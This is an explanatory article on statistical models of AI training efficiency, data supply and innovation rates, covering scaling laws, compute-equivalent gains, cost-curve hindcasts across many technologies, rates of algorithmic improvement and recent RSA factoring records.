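# Statistical models of training efficiency, training data supply and the rate of innovation

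## What the models forecast and the quantities they use

Statistical models of AI progress are equations that researchers fit to records of past progress and extend into the future. One input is hardware, meaning how many chips developers can buy and how fast the chips run. The models also deal with three other quantities. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train an AI model to a given level of performance. The data stock is the amount of human-written public text available for training. The rate of innovation is how fast new ideas arrive, in AI or any other technology, and how much improvement each round of research produces.

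These quantities are connected. As training becomes more efficient, a model needs less computation, and usually less text, to reach a given ability. Efficiency rises because people do research, so a forecast of efficiency depends on an assumption about research effort, even when the date is the only variable in the equation. Training text also affects efficiency. Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, argued in February 2026 that most of what the literature calls "algorithmic progress" may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

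According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective computation more than tenfold a year, with efficiency contributing about two-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The combined growth would be ninefold a year if efficiency were improving twofold, and 45-fold if it were improving tenfold.

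### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and large models have billions or trillions of them. Software splits the training text into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole dataset.

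A language model is usually scored by its loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because nobody could predict every next word of ordinary prose with certainty.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For N parameters and D tokens, it is approximately

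C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 in 6ND by counting operations. Passing one token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N, for a total of 6N per token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a full count for six models, with totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

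Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, therefore replaces N with the number of active parameters per token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its 2026 model V4-Pro, of which 49 billion are active, and more than 32 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or a little over 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate the training compute more than thirtyfold.

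### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted equation that gives the loss from the parameters and tokens. Most of the models of language-model efficiency start from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. The constants A and B set how large the terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they fall.

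Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the equation and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original team confirmed that its constants were off because its fitting software had stopped too early. With the refitted values, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth. Doubling the text cuts the text penalty by about as much, and neither doubling changes the other penalty or E.

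Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose: a model twice as large can see only half as much text. The best split is the point where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving that together with 6ND = C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, and parameters and text should grow in step.

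In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had proposed a very different rule, in which N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each by about 3.2 times, keeping the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained on under a quarter of the text.

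| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion active | 32 trillion | about 650 | 9.4 × 10^24 |

The refitted equation gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00 for Gopher and 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.97 for Chinchilla. No training can remove the 1.817 that makes up most of each loss, so the small difference between the two is a larger share of the loss that training can reduce. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this was only one pair of large runs, and the training methods differed slightly in ways other than the split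 between model size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 rule's large error on a training schedule that did not adapt to the amount of text and on the small size of most of the models in the earlier experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work, which added that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, a large share of the total in a small model. The 2022 rule has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but they refitted the law under each reading and still got about 20 tokens per parameter.

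Developers now routinely ignore the ratio because it minimises the compute needed to train a model, not the compute needed to run it afterwards. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately overtrain models far above the line to get a small model that takes little compute to run. V4-Pro, at about 650 tokens per active parameter, is an example.

Under the 2022 rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a training run with a hundred times more compute needs ten times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens. Overtrained models need even more. Forecasts of training compute can therefore be used to estimate when developers will exhaust the stock of available text.

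### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

There is no obvious way to compare a technique that adds ten percentage points on a mathematics test with one that lowers the loss by 0.05. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed expressing all such improvements in terms of training compute. If a model is trained with compute C and then improved, and C′ is the estimated training compute needed to reach the same performance without the improvement, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

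Suppose the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2 × 10^23, a gain of 5. A developer who adopts the new method and still uses 10^24 FLOP gets the performance that the old method would have delivered with 5 × 10^24. This last figure, physical compute multiplied by the gain, is the effective compute. If both methods have the same best ratio of tokens to parameters, the new method also needs less text to reach the same loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1.8 trillion tokens and a run of 2 × 10^23 uses about 0.8 trillion, a reduction by a factor of √5.

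In practice researchers can often establish only a lower bound on the gain. Davidson and colleagues looked at Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that other researchers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. This doesn't show that tool use is worth 20 times the compute in general, because more compute tends to help with nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with particular tasks.

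The gain also depends on the baseline and possibly on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write it as a function of compute, f(C), so a single number such as "5×" is its value at one chosen scale. If f(C) rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a measurement on small models will understate the gain that large models get from the same idea.

### Yearly factors and halving times

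Some authors report efficiency growth as a factor per year and others as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. If the need falls by a factor g each year, then after t months it has fallen by g^(t/12). Setting that equal to 2 gives

halving time in months = 12 · ln 2 / ln g

For g = 3 this is 8.32/1.10, or 7.6 months.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Fall over five years, if the rate holds |
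|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 32× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 243× |
| 4× | 6 months | 1,024× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

A halving time of h months converts to a yearly factor of g = 2^(12/h). The choice of unit can make estimates look more or less alike. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three published estimates, a halving time of 8 months, a factor of 4 a year and a factor of 3 a year. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and about 7½ months, which look close, but over five years the gap between 3× and 4× a year compounds to more than a factor of four. Ho's own best guess, counting post-training as well as pre-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Over five years, 2× a year compounds to a 32-fold saving and 50× a year to a saving of about 300 million-fold.

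### Trends, intervals and hindcasts

Most of these rates come from a log-linear trend. If a quantity falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line, which the forecaster fits to past data and extends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the trend for the cost of a technology as p_t = p_0 · e^(μt), where p_0 is the starting cost and μ is the rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. A scaling law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and the loss is measured above its floor E. Its slope can change between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions of data rather than as theorems.

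A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) added a time trend to the scaling law and estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to a yearly factor of 1.8× to 5.3×. The interval accounts for noise in the data but assumes the equation is right. If the equation is wrong, the true value may well lie outside the interval.

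Intervals can also be miscalculated. Hoffmann and colleagues reported from their fitted equation that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The error again came from the software that stopped too early.

A hindcast is a stricter test of an equation than its fit to past data. The forecaster fits the equation only to data from before some past date, then forecasts later years whose outcomes are already known. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a hindcast of the number of transistors per processor in which researchers fitted data from 1970 to 2014 and forecast 2014 to 2018. Every actual value fell inside the forecast range. Forecasts for six energy technologies did worse. Both expert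 judgement and fitted trends tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

An equation with enough adjustable constants can fit both the chance variation in past data and the underlying pattern. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found this problem in an equation from the economist William Nordhaus that related costs to both time and accumulated production. It fitted the historical data well but made large, erratic errors on years left out of the fit, so they dropped it from their comparison.

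Training compute for notable AI models has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, about 4.1-fold a year by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Because compute has risen so steadily over time, an equation that attributes efficiency gains to the passage of time and one that attributes them to larger training runs can fit the same history about equally well. Their forecasts diverge only when the growth of compute changes, so a hindcast can't distinguish them if the held-out years come from the same period of steady growth. A hindcast also does little to test a forecast about data scarcity, because years of plentiful text contain no observations of what happens when the text runs out.

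## Cost curves tested on many technologies

Records of manufacturing costs go back much further than records of AI training, and they cover products as different as transistors, beer and titanium. Researchers have used them to check whether a trend fitted to one period predicts the next. Most of these tests compare a formula in which costs fall over time with one in which costs fall as cumulative production grows.

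### The rival formulas

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Forecasters now use the name "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage a year. Wright's law dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time cumulative output doubled.

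Nagy and colleagues tested both, along with a version of Wright's law lagged by one year and three formulas from other authors. In the table, y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, q is the year's production and x is cumulative production. The other letters are constants that the forecaster fits.

| Formula | Equation | Costs depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | y = B·e^(−mt) | time |
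| Wright | y = B·x^(−w) | cumulative production |
| Goddard | y = B·q^(−s) | the year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log y = b + a·log q + c·log(x − q) | the year's production and all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | log y = b + at + c·log x | time and cumulative production |

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). In early studies, cost fell by about 20% per doubling, which makes w about a third. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) attribute that regularity to a biased choice of examples.

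The choice between formulas matters for policy. If costs depend on time alone, they will fall no matter what anyone does. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. Goddard attributed the fall in costs to economies of scale, so under his formula costs would rise again if yearly output shrank.

### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that Moore's and Wright's laws become the same curve when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production is x = A·e^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

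y = B·e^(−m·ln(x/A)/g) = B·A^(m/g)·x^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. A forecaster who has only cost and production figures cannot tell whether Moore's law or Wright's law produced them.

The identity holds closely in real data. In Lafond and colleagues' figures for solar modules, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.381, and fitting Wright's law directly gives w = 0.380. For transistors, the ratio is 0.856 and the fitted value is 0.849. The match is worse for wind turbines, at 0.106 and 0.071, because their production grew much more erratically.

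Adding up production over the years smooths out booms and slumps, so cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate and the two laws are hard to tell apart. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing. If production grows about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as that of production itself.

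### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records of 10 to 39 years. They ran hindcasts with each formula for each technology, starting from successive past years and forecasting the cost in every later year on record. They dropped Nordhaus's formula because its errors were erratic, which left 37,745 forecast errors.

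Their headline result, that error grows by about 2.5% a year, is easy to misread. They took the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, ignored its sign, and then took the square root, because the square root grew in roughly a straight line with the forecast horizon:

√|log error| ≈ a + b·(years ahead)

The starting value a was between 0.16 and 0.19 for every formula, and the slope b was between 0.024 and 0.028. So the 2.5% is a rise of 0.025 a year in this square root, and the error in the cost itself grows at an increasing rate. With a = 0.17, b = 0.025 and base-10 logarithms, the root error one year ahead is 0.195. Its square is 0.038, and 10^0.038 is 1.09, a miss of about 9%. The typical miss is a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead and 2.8 twenty years ahead.

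Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster with the forecast horizon, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's formula was significantly worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience contains information that the current scale of production does not. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long horizons, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise.

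All of these differences were small. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond kept Moore's law but changed the treatment of noise. In the earlier test, costs scattered around a fixed line, so a bad year had no effect on the years after it. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

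y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation σ. A shortage that raises the cost by 10% this year also raises the expected cost in every later year by 10%.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ and multiplies the result by τ. This can go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks pile up, which adds a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of σ²/m, and extending a wrong slope over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Together,

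variance of the forecast error ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Eleven years of data contain ten yearly changes, so m = 10. For a five-year forecast the bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5, and the standard deviation of the error is σ√7.5, or 2.74σ. With Farmer and Lafond's values for solar modules, μ = −0.10 and σ = 0.15, the central forecast is that the cost falls to e^(−0.5), or 61% of today's, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Because the forecaster also has to estimate σ from only ten changes, the 95% range extends 2.26 standard deviations each way, from 24% to 154% of today's cost. The range includes a rise of half over five years, even though costs fell by 10% a year over the previous decade.

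| Record available | 95% range for the cost after five years (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 16 to 226 |
| 11 years | 24 to 154 |
| 21 years | 28 to 133 |
| μ and σ known exactly | 31 to 117 |

A longer record has limited benefit because future shocks account for two-thirds of the variance in the 11-year case.

Even these ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years on 53 technologies, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to be followed by more of the same. Applying the same correction for this to every technology made the formula fit the data. In the 11-year example, the correction widens the range to roughly 18% to 203% of today's cost.

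The choice of sample also makes forecasting look easier than it is in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. A forecaster partway through one of these records would not have known to exclude that technology.

Still, the solar forecast has done well so far, with costs falling slightly faster than predicted but staying well within the forecast range. Farmer and Lafond started from a module price of $0.82 a watt in 2013, and their central rate implies about $0.30 by 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical 2023 cost of $0.26. Converting that from 2020 to 2013 dollars would widen the gap a little.

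### Later tests

Lafond and colleagues reformulated Wright's law as a random walk so that they could compare it with Moore's law on equal terms. They tested both on 51 technologies, giving Wright's law the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those of Moore's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount, as Sahal's identity would suggest.

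The two laws can be told apart only when there is a break in the growth of production, and the evidence from such breaks is mixed. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report that a study of military production in the Second World War attributed roughly equal shares of the fall in costs to growing experience and to a separate time trend. They also cite earlier work in which performance kept improving exponentially in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, which favours Moore's law. However, Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 comparison that strongly favoured Wright's law.

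Solar power may soon provide a cleaner test of Moore's law against Wright's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth in deployment has to slow before then. The median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law under plausible scenarios of slower growth. They consider the choice of method an open question, and the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

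In Baumgärtner and Farmer's results for wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a growing share of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single exponential fitted to the total cost would not capture this leveling off.

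*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts by experts and by fitted curves, made from various past years for six energy technologies, with actual costs in 2019. The models did better than the experts. Their ranges captured the actual costs more often, and their medians were closer. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers cautioned that they had studied only one period and a set of related technologies. Because the six technologies benefited from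 the same policies, they count as fewer than six independent tests.

Experts may be more useful if they are asked to rate a technology's characteristics. In a 2024 study by Sievert and others, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rated how complex a design was and how much it had to be customised for each site. The researchers used data on older technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

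### How much improvement rates differ

The cost databases contain whatever data researchers happened to have published, a large share of it on chemicals. To cover a broader range of technologies, Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates from patents. They sorted about 5 million US patents, granted from 1976 to 2015, by class in two classification systems, one American and one international. They counted each overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other as a technology if it contained at least 100 patents. This gave 1,757 technologies covering 97% of the patents.

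Next they measured how central each technology's patents were in the citation network, meaning how often a patent lies on a citation path between other patents. Using 30 technologies with measured performance records, they fitted an equation relating the improvement rate to average centrality, then used it to predict the rate for all 1,757 technologies. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, a closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate, so it accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

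Most technologies improve slowly. The average rate is 19% a year, but more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 exceed the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues use for computer chips.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% |
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
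| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| E-commerce | 122.8% |
| Management of client-server networks | 228.8% |

The number of patents in a field, a rough proxy for research effort, had almost no relation to how fast the field improved. The 20 technologies predicted to improve fastest all involve software, where the estimates are weakest. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that long performance records for software hardly exist, so the equation was fitted to other technologies and its most extreme predictions are almost impossible to check.

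### What carries over to training efficiency

The nearest thing to a unit cost in AI is the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Like a unit cost, it falls over time and researchers can plot its logarithm. But the performance targets in AI keep changing, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same product today as it was in 1990. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against joining different measures into one trend. For example, the price of running a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5 on a set of exam questions fell more than 280-fold in two years, but that price isn't directly comparable to the compute needed to train an image classifier.

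Wright's law also needs a count of production, and AI has no obvious one. Candidates include the number of models trained, the compute used to train them and the hours researchers have worked. The choice would affect the forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that different reasonable ways of counting experience gave materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) likens the scaling laws of neural networks to Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft. But that comparison covers how one model improves as it trains on more text. A forecast of training efficiency concerns how the whole field gets better at training models, which a scaling law with fixed constants does not include.

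Sahal's identity also applies to training efficiency. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated a halving time of about 8 months. Suppose also that cumulative training compute is the right measure of experience and has grown 4.1-fold a year, in step with the largest training runs. Then the exponent in Wright's law is w = ln 3/ln 4.1 = 0.78, and Moore's law and Wright's law fit the past equally well. If the growth of cumulative compute slowed to twofold a year, Moore's law would still predict a threefold yearly gain, while Wright's law would predict 2^0.78, or about 1.7-fold. Over five years, the predicted gain would be 243-fold under Moore's law and 15-fold under Wright's law.

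The record for language models is also short, at roughly a decade, and there is only one. Farmer and Lafond could check their error formula because they had dozens of technologies to pool. Applying it to training efficiency assumes that AI behaves like those technologies. On that assumption the uncertainty is very large, because technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relation in two ways. For a threefold yearly gain, a logarithmic rate of 1.10, one fit gives a σ of about 0.54 and the other about 0.86. With 11 years of data, the 95% range for the gain over five years runs from about 8-fold to 7,000-fold with the smaller σ, and from almost no gain to nearly 50,000-fold with the larger. Both ranges involve some extrapolation, since the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of 0.84.

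## How fast algorithms improve across computing

A better algorithm solves the same problem with less computation, as does more efficient training, so the history of algorithms is a closer comparison for AI training than the history of solar panels or aircraft. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Their evidence came from a single kind of program, linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson (2021) checked whether the claim held more widely in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*

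### Counting improvements in 113 families

Sherry and Thompson grouped algorithms into families that each solve one problem. For example, eighteen ways of sorting a list by comparing its items form one family. To decide which problems mattered, they used 57 textbooks from 11 fields such as cryptography and robotics, one per field for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. They then traced improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each.

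They compared algorithms by how the worst-case number of operations grows with the input size, n. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, needs about n² operations to sort n items. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs about n·log n. This growth pattern, called asymptotic complexity, leaves out constant factors and smaller terms, so 0.5(n² + n) counts as n².

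Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the asymptotic complexity. They excluded approximate methods, quantum algorithms, and old algorithms run on several processors or on a graphics chip (GPU). By this strict standard, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

They converted each family's total gain into an average yearly rate:

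yearly improvement = (operations with the first algorithm / operations with the latest)^(1/t) − 1

Here t is the number of years, excluding those before 1940 so that an algorithm from ancient Greece would not automatically get a rate near zero. Replacing one exponential running time with a smaller one counted as no improvement, because no computer could solve a large problem even with the smaller one.

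### Why the gain depends on problem size

Suppose a family of algorithms improves from n² to n·log n operations. The number of operations falls by a factor of n/log n. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 1,000/10 = 100 for a list of 1,000 items and 1,000,000/20 = 50,000 for a list of a million. Spread over 40 years, the same discovery is a gain of 12% a year for the shorter list and 31% a year for the longer one. Neural networks may behave similarly, since some training improvements seem to save a larger share of compute in larger runs.

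Sherry and Thompson calculated improvement rates for 110 of the algorithm families at three problem sizes. They measured hardware improvement from 1978 to 2017 with SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

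The median family outpaces hardware only when n reaches about a trillion. But the median poorly describes the typical family, because improvement rates fall into two large clusters. Just under half of the families hardly improved, even at large problem sizes. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose running time is polynomial, such as n³. The time needed to build the best possible binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, went from exponential to n³ to n·log n in 1971 alone, and nobody has since found an exact method with a lower asymptotic running time.

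Leaving out constants could exaggerate these improvements if algorithms with lower asymptotic complexity also had much larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps in the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families, mostly from published pseudocode. The gains were nearly identical with constants included. They cautioned that the remaining families might differ, since more complicated algorithms have steps that are harder to count and may also have larger constants.

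A yearly average can also hide when the progress happened. The maximum subarray problem is to find the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first solution, in 1977, took n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Two improvements in the next two years brought this to n² and then n·log n, and another in 1982 brought it to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain. By comparison, hardware improved about 30,000-fold over 30 years, according to a talk reported by the Computing Community Consortium (2024). Averaged over 1977 to 2019, the algorithm's gain is 93% a year, but all of it came in the first five years.

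Most algorithm families go a long time between improvements. From 1940 to 2019, a family with a running time proportional to n³ had on average a 1.55% chance per year of improving to n². If that chance is the same every year, the probability of no such improvement in 20 years is about 73%. The share of known families that researchers improved was 34% in the 1970s and fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson could not say why it fell. Some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best, the easier discoveries may have run out, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods.

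### Six domains and the share due to hardware

Users care about a whole program's performance, which also depends on constant factors, clever shortcuts and hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) measured this using contest results, ratings and records. Grace treated chess and Go as a single domain, game playing.

| Domain | Rate of improvement | Part played by algorithms |
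|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year | nearly all, as contest hardware barely changed |
| Chess | 50 Elo rating points a year | about half |
| Go | one handicap stone a year | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | exponential, varying by application | about half |
| Operations research (mixed integer programming) | speed roughly doubles each year | nearly all, as tests used fixed hardware |
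| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | not separated from hardware |

Boolean satisfiability means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Mixed integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send.

Overall, Grace estimated that the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. According to one report, algorithms sped up simulations of magnetic materials by seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, compared with three from hardware. But Grace noted that the report was written to support funding for such simulations, so its examples were probably among the most impressive available.

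The satisfiability data indicate roughly how much this kind of selection matters. Progress was much slower in contests, whose organisers choose the problems in advance, than in surveys that picked problems afterwards to illustrate how far the field had come. The yearly doubling in mixed integer programming also attracted attention because it was fast. Even the contest figures depend on how progress is calculated. Grace's summary gives 5–15% a year, while the detailed results for handcrafted and industrial problems show solution times falling by 19% a year.

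Algorithms and hardware have no obvious reason to contribute similar amounts. The economist Robin Hanson suggested on the blog Overcoming Bias that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers get faster. If he is right, hardware is partly responsible for the gains that Grace credits to algorithms, and the two are not independent inputs to a forecast. His explanation also implies that algorithms for parallel hardware should keep improving as fast as before, because that hardware has kept improving.

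Grace found that progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps. These findings are compatible because they describe different things. A satisfiability solver contains many techniques, and a contest averages its speed over many problems, so uneven changes can produce moderate progress overall. Between consecutive contests two years apart, the time needed for 189 repeated problems fell by 35% on average, but the reductions on individual problems were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%, and a few problems took longer.

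Even whole programs sometimes improve suddenly. Almost all the improvement in chess programs between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Solution times in the satisfiability contests also fell unevenly, by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. Grace's machine learning data are also out of date. AI Impacts, a research group that maintains a summary of the study, noted in 2017 that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013.

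### The factoring record in 2026

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a larger number. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this being impractical for very large numbers, and in 1991 the company behind it published a list of large numbers as a factoring challenge. In February 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits (829 bits). *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the computation took 2,700 core-years. The same team had factored the 240-digit RSA-240 in December 2019.

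The record then stood for six and a half years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of the AI developer Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 digits, as PostQuantum.com reported that month. The record had therefore risen by 20 digits since 2020, or about 3 a year. At Grace's older rate of 5.5 digits a year, it would have reached about 286 digits.

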